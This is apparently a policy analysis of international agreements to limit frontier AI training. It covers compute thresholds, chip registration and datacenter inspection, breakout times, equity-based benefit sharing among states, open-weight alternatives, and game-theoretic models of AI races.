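The chip counts extend a calculation by Scher and colleagues, in which 16 H100s running at half their peak speed take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the project leaves its limit at 10^27 FLOP, other states can soon build the forbidden capability legally. If it lowers the limit, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

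All three drafts allow the threshold to change, so a state that signs will probably have to give up more over time. Forethought leaves the threshold to the project and does not list it among the major decisions, so the United States could probably change it alone. A country might lose its good standing for training a kind of model that was legal the year before.

Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, so a project that lowered its compute limit on a schedule would have fallen that far behind. This is one reason the MIRI draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

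But Epoch suspects that better data may explain most of the gains. If so, a ban would have to cover the people who produce and filter data as well as those who design algorithms. A benefit share could speed up the erosion, since a state with access to the project's models could train its own models on their answers.

### Finding the chips

As the first step in verification, the MIRI draft would give each state 120 days to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and governments would update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them at declared sites. To move any, they would need permission and have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified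 its destruction.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the datacenter. It helps that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using ASML's machines. China's own chip industry is the main exception.

An inventory is more likely to miss small clusters than large ones. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its buildings and electricity use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. On these estimates, intelligence services could enforce a 10^27 FLOP threshold fairly well at first. But if training efficiency triples each year, the cluster needed to match such a run within a year shrinks below 10,000 chips after about 13 months, or in less than five months if efficiency improves twentyfold each year.

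Public evidence suggests the first inventory would have large gaps. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that Epoch's dataset covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, although it was designed to include the biggest sites and probably did. Governments could do better with sales records, police powers and spies.

Smuggling is harder to deal with. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, three times as many as are needed for a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP. Any smuggled chips may be spread among many buyers, but a treaty inspectorate would have to check whether they were.

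### Looking inside the datacenter

Inspectors would need to check what the chips are doing as well as where they are, because companies use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so one option is to connect them with slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If inspectors could not tell what a machine was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

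Scher and colleagues do not yet trust remote monitoring, so people would have to be on site continuously until chips have built-in controls that could withstand a capable government. They think developing those controls would take two to five years. Military and intelligence datacenters would get lighter checks because governments would probably refuse anything stricter, which would give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it.

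Even good monitoring may not show what a finished model is working on. A datacenter whose models are doing AI research can look much like one whose models are writing software for customers. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this gap was manageable because they did not think existing models could speed up AI development much. That assumption is now harder to defend. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured by what it would cost at public prices, was doubling roughly every month.

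For undeclared sites, the MIRI draft relies on challenge inspections. A state with credible evidence could request one, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each state would face at most 20 a year. The approval procedure is weak because the Executive Council must agree by consensus and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft would be stronger with the same rule.

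Whistleblowers could reveal violations that inspectors cannot see. Training a frontier model takes many skilled people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these staff and keep track of where they work. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum, along with their family. Whistleblowing would probably work best against a large secret project in a country whose citizens can travel. It would work less well against a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers, or in a country that monitors its scientists' families.

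### Whether a monopoly needs less monitoring

Powerful states may refuse these limits and checks. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the nuclear inspections that apply largely to regional powers. States have even more reason to refuse inspection where AI overlaps with cyber weapons, which, unlike missiles, lose most of their value once others know about them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear example of major powers limiting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

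They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, an idea many people favoured for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. A monopoly would require less invasive monitoring than verified limits on many national projects, though it might erode national sovereignty. The claim about monitoring is plausible because if only one project may train large models, any large run elsewhere is a violation, and inspectors only need to detect it. Under national limits, they would have to go inside every laboratory and judge whether the work is legal.

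The argument holds up well at 10^27 FLOP, because a cluster of 32,000 chips is visible from outside, but it mostly fails at 10^24. The MIRI draft bans large runs for everyone, with a few approved exceptions, so its inspectors would have to judge whether a large run was legal only in those cases. They would still need to be inside the datacenters, because the chips that run permitted models can also train forbidden ones.

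Closing the rival laboratories would not remove those chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half. A monopoly therefore reduces the need for monitoring most when its threshold is high, and reduces it less as better algorithms force the threshold down. Outside states would also want to inspect the monopoly itself, to make sure it was not preparing to use AI against them. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

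### Narrow or total restraint

A state could give up only a few kinds of frontier training. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving the joint project a monopoly only on training runs above the threshold that are also aimed at two kinds of dangerous abilities: automating AI research or chip design, which could set off an intelligence explosion, and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Everyone else could still build large models for other purposes.

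Governments would also fund AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. This approach, called differential AI development, speeds up helpful kinds of AI relative to dangerous ones. It should make restraint easier to accept, because companies could keep selling advanced models and states outside the project would feel less left behind. Forethought argues that some AI abilities are good for a rival to have. For example, the United States and a rival would both gain if each had AI that could find mutually beneficial treaties.

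In one version, a trusted developer would need permission for each large training run. In a looser and riskier version, it could train any model without permission, but producing one that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research would be a crime. Forethought thinks either version could work without a precise definition of the forbidden ability, just as courts punish financial fraud without a complete list of its forms. Only a few companies could afford such runs, so the project could test their models throughout training and place its own supervisors among their staff, and penalties could include prison.

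The comparison with fraud works for a company whose government wants to enforce the law, but much less well when the government itself cheats or protects a company that does, because nobody can imprison a state.

A more basic difficulty is that AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, which is also among the most valuable things companies sell. A model that is excellent at programming will be useful for AI research even if no one intended it. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on coding agents, so ordinary commercial products might fail the test by the time governments signed a treaty.

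Forethought admits that someone might also retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. MIRI's draft would limit further training to 10^23 FLOP to prevent something similar, but this would be hard to enforce. By the draft's own figures, 16 H100s would reach the limit in 73 days, and people could keep that many chips without declaring them.

Compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its initial training if OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier models, which it did not. Inspectors can still use a compute threshold to decide where to look, but under narrow restraint they must also judge what they find. Narrow restraint also gives up much of the advantage of a monopoly, because large training runs outside the project would no longer be illegal in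 themselves.

Total restraint is easier to check, but states are harder to persuade to accept it. The MIRI draft softens it by letting the inspectorate allow activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology even above the limit. For a joint project, the permission version of Forethought's proposal seems the better starting point, provided that the project refuses permission when it can't tell what a model will be able to do. In practice, that condition might come close to a total ban.

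### How quickly a state could return

A state can keep every promise in these drafts and still have its chips, its datacenters and most of its researchers. Its breakout time is how long it would take to return to the frontier after deciding to do so.

For a state with the largest datacenters, the training run itself would be short. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many of these runs the site could complete each month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could have reached 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks. Lee expected capacity at the largest site to more than double by the end of 2026, which would cut the time to about five weeks. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about a week. These figures leave out the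 experiments and data preparation before a run, and a team that had stopped frontier work would need time to catch up. A state with a tenth of the capacity of today's largest site would need most of a year for the run alone.

Governments could lengthen breakout time by destroying chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still keep the chips, because existing AI is useful and they expect monitoring to work. Their draft instead lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, so that no country can stockpile chips before leaving the agreement.

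Forethought's draft might gradually lengthen breakout time, though it doesn't mention this effect. It lists buying frontier chips as a member benefit, which implies that non-members in good standing could not buy them. Their existing chips would be out of date within a few years. China, whose restraint matters most, makes its own chips and would be less affected.

The right to leave also matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training, and recommends that a party be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction so far of a datacenter large enough to reach the cap took about four months, and if a country outside the agreement started building one, members would want to be free to respond before it was finished. Four months is shorter than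 the notice period in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. If a benefit-share agreement used the same term, the joint project would get four months' warning, and the departing state could use that time to prepare a training run that took five weeks.

Both powerful and weak states have used withdrawal clauses. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Otherwise, the agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise the cap. The parties could extend the five-year term by two years if they could not agree.

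One possible condition for raising the cap is the creation of a global AI project. Scher and colleagues also list this as a possible condition for ending the halt. Everyone would stop before the project began, which would reverse Forethought's order of events. Finke warns that any state whose membership was required could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

A short breakout time makes a state's promise of restraint less reassuring, but it also gives the state more to bargain with. The project has a reason to keep paying a state that could resume racing within weeks, whereas a state that has given up its chips and lost its researchers depends on the project's goodwill. States would therefore want to keep as much capacity as the agreement allowed, and the project would want them to keep as little as possible. That capacity would protect them only while the project's lead was small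 enough to close. For example, a state that could repeat last year's largest training run in five weeks would have little leverage over a project whose AI was already designing its own successors.

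## What a state would receive in return

A state that promises not to race for AGI gives up a chance at wealth, security and influence, so a benefit share would have to replace some of each. Most writing about sharing the gains from AI focuses on poorer countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three motives: faster growth in low- and middle-income countries, national control over technology, and the foreign-policy aims of the states that lead in AI. Offering benefits in exchange for restraint mostly serves the third motive. The leading state wants something in return, as the United States did when it financed Europe's recovery under the Marshall Plan and gained stronger allies and export markets.

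Such benefits could persuade states to join an agreement on safe development, or they could secure the leader's position so that it had time to slow down and work on safety. Either way, it matters whether they change the balance of power. Cash, medicines and supervised use of a model mostly wouldn't, while model weights, offensive weapons or a veto over the project's decisions would. The distinction isn't sharp, since a large enough irrevocable income would also buy power. A state that had to close a serious AI programme would probably ask for power as well as other benefits, but the treaty drafts offer outsiders very little power.

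Dennis and colleagues sort what a leading state could share into development resources, access to AI systems, and money.

### Chips, people and know-how

Development resources are computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. The provider can take some of these back more easily than others. It can cut off access to cloud computing at any moment, but it would need the recipient's help to recover chips from the recipient's datacenters, and it cannot take back an explanation of a training method.

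The United States would be the main provider of benefits. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone there and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI data summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Compute alone may not help much, because a country also needs engineers who can use it. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

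A recipient might use the resources to race. Chips that a ministry runs for weather forecasting might also train a forbidden model, and extra resources could tempt a state to enter a race in which it had been too far behind to compete. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could detect this by classifying their customers' work.

Forethought's draft avoids the problem by offering non-members no development resources and reserving frontier chips for members. This makes restraint easier to enforce, but it withholds the benefit that would most help a country build its own AI industry.

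### Access to the project's models

A state could get access through ordinary applications, a copy of the weights, or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Forethought's draft offers outsiders an API. The project would keep the weights, could monitor or refuse requests, and could end the service almost instantly. The government of the country hosting the computers could also order the project to stop the service, as the US government did with Mythos in June 2026.

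The project would choose which models to offer. It might sell models a generation or more behind its best, slow them down, or replace a general model with narrow ones for medicine or logistics. Each restriction reduces the risk that someone uses the models for cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, but also makes access less valuable. In Forethought's summary, outsiders would get "cheap restricted API access", but the treaty text only lets them buy access to models the project has decided to open up, and contains no terms on price.

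Price matters in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which Dennis and colleagues calculate as at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Those prices are nearly two years old, and the cost of a given amount of use was falling fast. But about a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access. The project could charge poor countries less, as some software and streaming companies do, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

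Most countries can already buy access to leading models, so the draft would put conditions on something they now have. China, however, was one of six countries in January 2025 where the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined to offer their services. Access would be a new benefit for China, but the models offered would compete with China's own.

### Money from the 10% pool

Money is the most flexible benefit, because a government can spend it on AI, hospitals or anything else. The payer can withhold the next payment but can't recover what the recipient has spent. Money carries less risk of misuse than chips or models, although a government could waste it or keep it from the people who need it.

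Voluntary schemes have a discouraging record. OpenAI at first capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap to go to a non-profit organisation, but it later planned to drop the cap to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues also describe a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid instead, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income.

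Forethought's draft relies on ownership rather than generosity. It divides half of the 10% of equity reserved for states in good standing equally among countries and the other half by population. Members receive everything that non-members in good standing receive, so they would apparently share in this pool too. If the project pays out all its profits, a state's yearly payment is

0.05 × Π × (1/N + p/W)

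where Π is the project's yearly profit, p is the state's population, N is the number of states that qualify and W is their combined population.

Suppose the profit is $1 trillion. That is about 15 times Anthropic's annual revenue rate in August 2026, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts at more than $65 billion. The pool would receive $100 billion. With 190 states and 8.3 billion people, each state would get $263 million plus about $6 per inhabitant. A state of one million people would get $269 million, or $269 per person.

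The table applies the formula to four countries, using round figures for population and GDP.

| Country | Population | GDP | Yearly payment | Per person | Share of GDP | Project profit needed for a payment of 1% of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $65 million | $263 million | $26,300 | About 400% | $2.5 billion |
| India | 1.47 billion | $4.2 trillion | $9.1 billion | $6 | 0.2% | $4.6 trillion |
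| France | 69 million | $3.5 trillion | $680 million | $10 | 0.02% | $52 trillion |
| China | 1.4 billion | $20 trillion | $8.7 billion | $6 | 0.04% | $23 trillion |

For China's payment to reach 1% of its GDP, the project would have to make $23 trillion a year, more than the whole Chinese economy produces. The true figure is probably higher, because AI that earned so much would presumably have made China's economy larger too.

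The formula gives the largest shares, relative to GDP, to states that could not have raced. Tuvalu would receive four times its GDP even though it had no means to train a competing model. Payments to such states would do hardly anything to prevent racing, but they may be defensible as fair, and the goodwill of many small states has some diplomatic value.

A different formula would help only a little. Even the entire $100 billion pool would be only 0.5% of China's GDP. Paying states according to their ability to race would also give them a reason to start AI programmes in order to be paid to stop. The money could also help fund a breakout. China's $8.7 billion share is more than the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project a leading training run will cost in 2028.

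The draft has no rule on when the project must pay out its profits. If training runs cost $1 trillion, the project might reinvest everything for years, and the states in good standing would own part of a valuable organisation without receiving any cash. The draft also seems to divide the pool among whichever states qualify, so the others would receive more if one state lost its good standing. If China lost its share, the United States would gain about $400 million a year. That is too little to decide a vote on China's standing, but it is an odd incentive to give the country with the most votes.

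### What a major power might want instead

A government that fears a rival's AGI is probably more worried about domination than about lost income. Forethought's draft partly addresses this fear. Besides the commitment on sovereignty, states in good standing get promises that no country will use AI to persecute people "on its own soil" and that they will receive a fair share of newly valuable resources.

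The sovereignty commitment is the part most relevant to China. It could be worth far more than $8.7 billion a year to China if China believed it. But it gives China nothing it could use if the members changed their minds, and whether they would keep the commitment once they had AGI is a separate problem.

The project could give the promise more substance by sharing defensive technology, such as tools for finding software flaws, detecting new pathogens or giving early warning of an attack. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space. This precedent is fairly weak, since debris from a collision would endanger both countries' satellites. Many defences would instead make the recipient more secure by reducing the other side's leverage. Better missile defences for China, for instance, would weaken America's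 nuclear deterrent.

The promise about resources is harder to value. An economy that doubled every year might soon use resources that almost nobody exploits today, such as sunlight in space or minerals on the Moon. The draft names no resources and gives no rule for dividing them fairly. Earlier promises of this kind have disappointed poorer countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that the United Nations called for space exploration to benefit everyone, yet most countries outside the rich world still lag behind in using space technology to develop their economies. A major power with its own rockets would have less reason to worry about being left out or to accept someone else's idea of a fair share.

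The draft's offer to a major power looks too small unless that power already trusts the project's members. Votes and access to kill switches would be more convincing, because they would let a state stop some abuses itself. China could get votes by buying equity and joining the project, but it would be paying for its influence, and the kill switches would still belong to the founders.

### Who qualifies, and who loses trade

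MAGIC would share benefits only with states that sign its treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as successors to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and perhaps a cure for cancer. MAGIC would check that each discovery was safe to release. Giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing, so all the signatories could have it. Later, general-purpose systems might produce enormous profits. Hausenloy and colleagues say members should share these equitably, but they don't propose a formula.

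Sharing scientific knowledge would be generous, but it would give states little incentive to sign. Once doctors in a hundred countries know how to cure a cancer, doctors elsewhere will soon know too. MAGIC could keep discoveries secret from non-signatories, but withholding a cancer cure to punish a government would be hard to defend.

Forethought's draft would pay non-members too, which suits a country that does not want to race but also does not want to join an American-led organisation. The draft does not define the "AI-related trade" that states not in good standing would lose. At first it might mean chips, software and access to models. But if AGI can do essentially all economically useful work, it will have helped to design or make most goods, and a ban on AI-related trade could become a ban on nearly all trade.

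This threat might do more than the payments to secure restraint. A small country could hardly survive such a ban. China could survive it more easily, and the ban would also hurt the members, who buy a great deal from China. Banned states could also keep trading with countries outside the project unless those countries enforced the ban. Forethought hopes to get commitments from non-members not to supply states that have lost their standing, possibly including China and Russia. Many of those non-members trade heavily with China, and $6 per inhabitant would not make up for losing that trade.

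Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could restrict trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. The draft's trade clause could easily work this way. For a country that now buys AI products freely, part of the benefit of good standing would be avoiding a new penalty.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

A country that wants AI without these conditions can download an open-weight model. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify them, and keep them permanently.

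The best open models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

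Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model matches the cybersecurity scores that the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A joint project could also keep its best models private, so its lead over open models might be larger than any of these figures.

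Open models are only three to seven months behind the best models, so the project would have difficulty selling older or restricted ones. Cloutier and colleagues think open models such as Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If the project offered outsiders a model a year behind its best, a free one might serve them better. China has even less reason to buy, since its own companies make the leading open models.

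Open models are not entirely free, because running them at scale takes chips, and most of the world's chips are in the United States. They are also dangerous in a way an API is not, because nobody can recall them. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Governments could decide that this danger is intolerable. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

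Open models would become a weaker alternative if the bargain succeeded, because the draft's limit on training runs would apply to them too. If the United States and China both complied, open models would improve only as far as better algorithms and data allowed below the limit, while the project moved ahead. Access to the project's models would become more valuable every year, and countries that lost it would have fewer alternatives. A government considering the offer should therefore think about which open models would exist five years after signing, as well as which ones it can download today.

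If China refused and kept publishing its models, states in good standing could take the project's money and also use Chinese AI, unless the ban on AI-related trade covered free downloads. The draft does not address this, and a ban on downloads would be very hard to enforce.

### The objection that sharing creates dependence

A country that accepts access to someone else's AI may come to rely on it. Dennis and colleagues describe how a favourable arrangement could later become coercive. A government might build its public services and economic plans around the foreign models, and the provider could then threaten to cut off access unless the government changed some policy. If the provider carried out the threat, the country could be worse off than if it had never taken part. Some leading states might welcome this influence.

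Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit sharing, on its current path, to strengthen the United States and China rather than the countries it is supposed to help. They compare it with global health agreements, under which poorer countries provide genetic resources for research but usually fail to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. The comparison is a fair warning about weak promises, but it applies less to equity, which would at least give a state a defined claim on the profits.

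Wiaterek and Snoeij propose that countries bargain harder. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand access to frontier models and help building its own. Smaller countries might gain similar leverage through regional alliances or with the help of middle powers. Bargaining harder seems realistic for India, but much less so for a country of one million people. Wiaterek and Snoeij call for more research on what bargaining power these countries have.

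Another reply is that most countries will depend on foreign AI whether or not they sign an agreement. Signing would stop them only from training the largest models, and many useful systems are far smaller. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone, and a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. A state could spend its benefit share on projects like these to reduce its dependence while keeping its promise not to race.

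They would not replace access to AGI, however. A recipient's access would be most secure if it had a copy of the model on its own chips, where nobody else could switch it off. Providing that copy would be a large risk for the project, because the recipient could remove the safeguards or use the copy to help build a more powerful model. One compromise would be to sell access to newer models through an API and give each recipient a copy of an older, well-tested one. A country that lost API access would then have to rely on a model a generation or two older, but its hospitals and tax offices could keep working.

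## When accepting a share is better than racing

A state is better off taking a benefit share than racing if the share is worth more than its chance of winning. The leading state is better off offering a share only if it would lose less by giving up the share than by racing. The model below illustrates both decisions with numbers that nobody has measured.

### A model with two states

In a simple model, two states, a leader and a laggard, could build AGI, which is worth 1 to whoever controls it. If they race, the laggard wins with probability p = 0.2 and the leader with probability 0.8. Racing also adds a risk d = 0.1 of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Under a deal, the laggard stops, and the leader builds AGI without that risk and gives the laggard a share of the value.

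For the laggard, racing is worth p(1 − d) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If x is the share it expects the leader to deliver, it should accept when x exceeds 0.18. For the leader, racing is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A deal leaves it with 1 − x, so it should offer one when x is below 0.28. Both states gain from any share between 0.18 and 0.28.

That range is 0.10 wide, the same as d, because racing reduces the total the two states have to divide from 1 to 1 − d on average. The laggard's chance of winning affects how large a share it needs, but not the width of the range. If racing added no risk, the laggard would want more than 0.2 and the leader would offer less than 0.2, so they would have nothing to bargain over.

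Only the risk that a deal removes widens the bargaining range. If a joint project had a 6% chance of disaster and a race had a 10% chance, the range would be 0.04 wide. People who think AGI is dangerous mainly because of haste therefore have more reason to want this bargain than people who think it is dangerous even if built slowly.

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. Suppose the leader thinks the risk is near zero and the laggard still puts it at 10%. The leader now values racing at 0.8 and will offer at most 0.2, so the range shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.20. In general, its width is (1 − p) times the leader's estimate of the risk plus p times the laggard's. With these numbers, the leader's estimate counts four times as much as the laggard's, so persuading the leader with a warning about AI disasters would help a deal more than persuading the laggard.

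A little overconfidence can then prevent a deal. If the leader sees no risk and puts the laggard's chance of winning at 15% rather than 20%, it will offer at most 0.15, which the laggard will refuse. Even when both governments accept the 10% risk, they will not reach a deal if the laggard rates its own chances more than about 11 percentage points higher than the leader does.

Distrust has a similar effect. The leader will not promise a share above 0.28, so the laggard will accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 64% likely to keep its promise. A leader that already has AGI may see little reason to do so.

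The model probably makes disaster look too mild, because it treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the winner's payoff as

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

where V is the value of AGI, S is the share that goes to the other side, π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, D is the cost of a global catastrophe and I is the investment. In a winner-takes-all race S is close to zero, and a benefit share would raise it by treaty. Adding a catastrophe cost of 1 for each state to the two-state model widens the range from 0.18–0.28 to 0.08–0.38. A government that fears the destruction of its country should accept much worse terms than one that fears a wasted investment.

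### Enmity and the number of racers

The two-state model treats the risk as fixed, but real competitors decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

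A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and the added risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them (higher n) or when they dislike each other more (higher e). If the formula gives more than 1, they take every precaution.

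The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1, a value that makes capability and caution equally important.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster risk if everybody knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The direction of these effects is more useful than the figures themselves, which are not forecasts, since a higher μ would lower every figure above zero. A benefit share has the same effect as lower enmity, because a state that will receive part of a rival's winnings loses less when the rival wins. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and a merger also reduces the number of teams. In their model, sharing therefore makes a race safer even if it does not stop it.

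They leave out enmities above 1, which would describe a government that would rather risk disaster than let its rival win. A benefit share might not be enough for such a government. They also give every team zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this means the disaster harms all teams equally. A government that expected an accident to hurt mainly the country where it happened would worry more about its own programme and less about its rival's.

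The table also shows that knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because two teams that know they are close have more reason to cut corners. This matters for a treaty whose inspectors would count each side's chips. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports more mixed results. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. Public information makes the race less risky than if each state knew only its own capability, except when a small lead makes victory very likely, as it probably would in an intelligence explosion. Inspections could therefore increase the risk if a treaty collapsed and the parties resumed racing with a better idea of how close they were.

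### Why sharing technology can work when payments cannot

Both of these models treat the race as a single event, so neither state can punish the other for breaking a promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race over many periods, in which each side can respond to the other's past actions. The draft is labelled "preliminary", and no finished version seems to have replaced it, so its numerical results are best treated as examples.

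In each period, a leader and a laggard decide whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ, in which case both states lose λ. Each discovery has a probability θ of producing "transformative AI", a loose term for a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, and neither state knows in advance which discovery will do so. Afterwards, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ. Each ordinary discovery produces a benefit of α per period, which the leader keeps if it alone has the discovery and the two states split if both have it.

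Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that both sides would keep without a court to enforce it. The laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader shares nothing after the last, transformative discovery. If the leader stops sharing too early, or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and the states go back to competing. While the deal lasts, the leader is certain to win and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying untested ideas.

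Whether the leader and the laggard both keep to a deal to share instead of race depends on how far apart they are. In one worked example, both prefer the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard is close enough to try to win. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

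In the example, whichever side loses the race, laggard or leader, suffers a loss of 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduced this loss to 1, the laggard was willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leader was never willing, because it no longer feared defeat enough to give technology away. High stakes can therefore make a deal possible if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

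If ordinary discoveries have low value, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a deal or gives up without one. If they are very valuable, both states race regardless of the gap. The Goldilocks effect appears at values in between. Current AI may be closer to the high end, because companies earn large revenues from each improvement long before anyone builds AGI.

Payments work differently, because the laggard falls further behind while it takes the money. As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and is willing to pay less. Eventually it may be able to stop paying without provoking one. The laggard can foresee this and would return to research before the gap became too large to close. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier. Because each side anticipates the other in this way, they never make the deal. A single large payment at the start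 also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race.

Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again, which gives the leader a reason to go on sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works but payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the transformative one is probably far off. In other cases both kinds of deal work, and in some only payments do.

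This is a serious problem for Forethought's draft treaty, which offers outsiders equity and API access but no development resources. Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. API access should therefore have the same weakness as money. Each year, states in good standing would fall further behind and the project would have less reason to treat them well.

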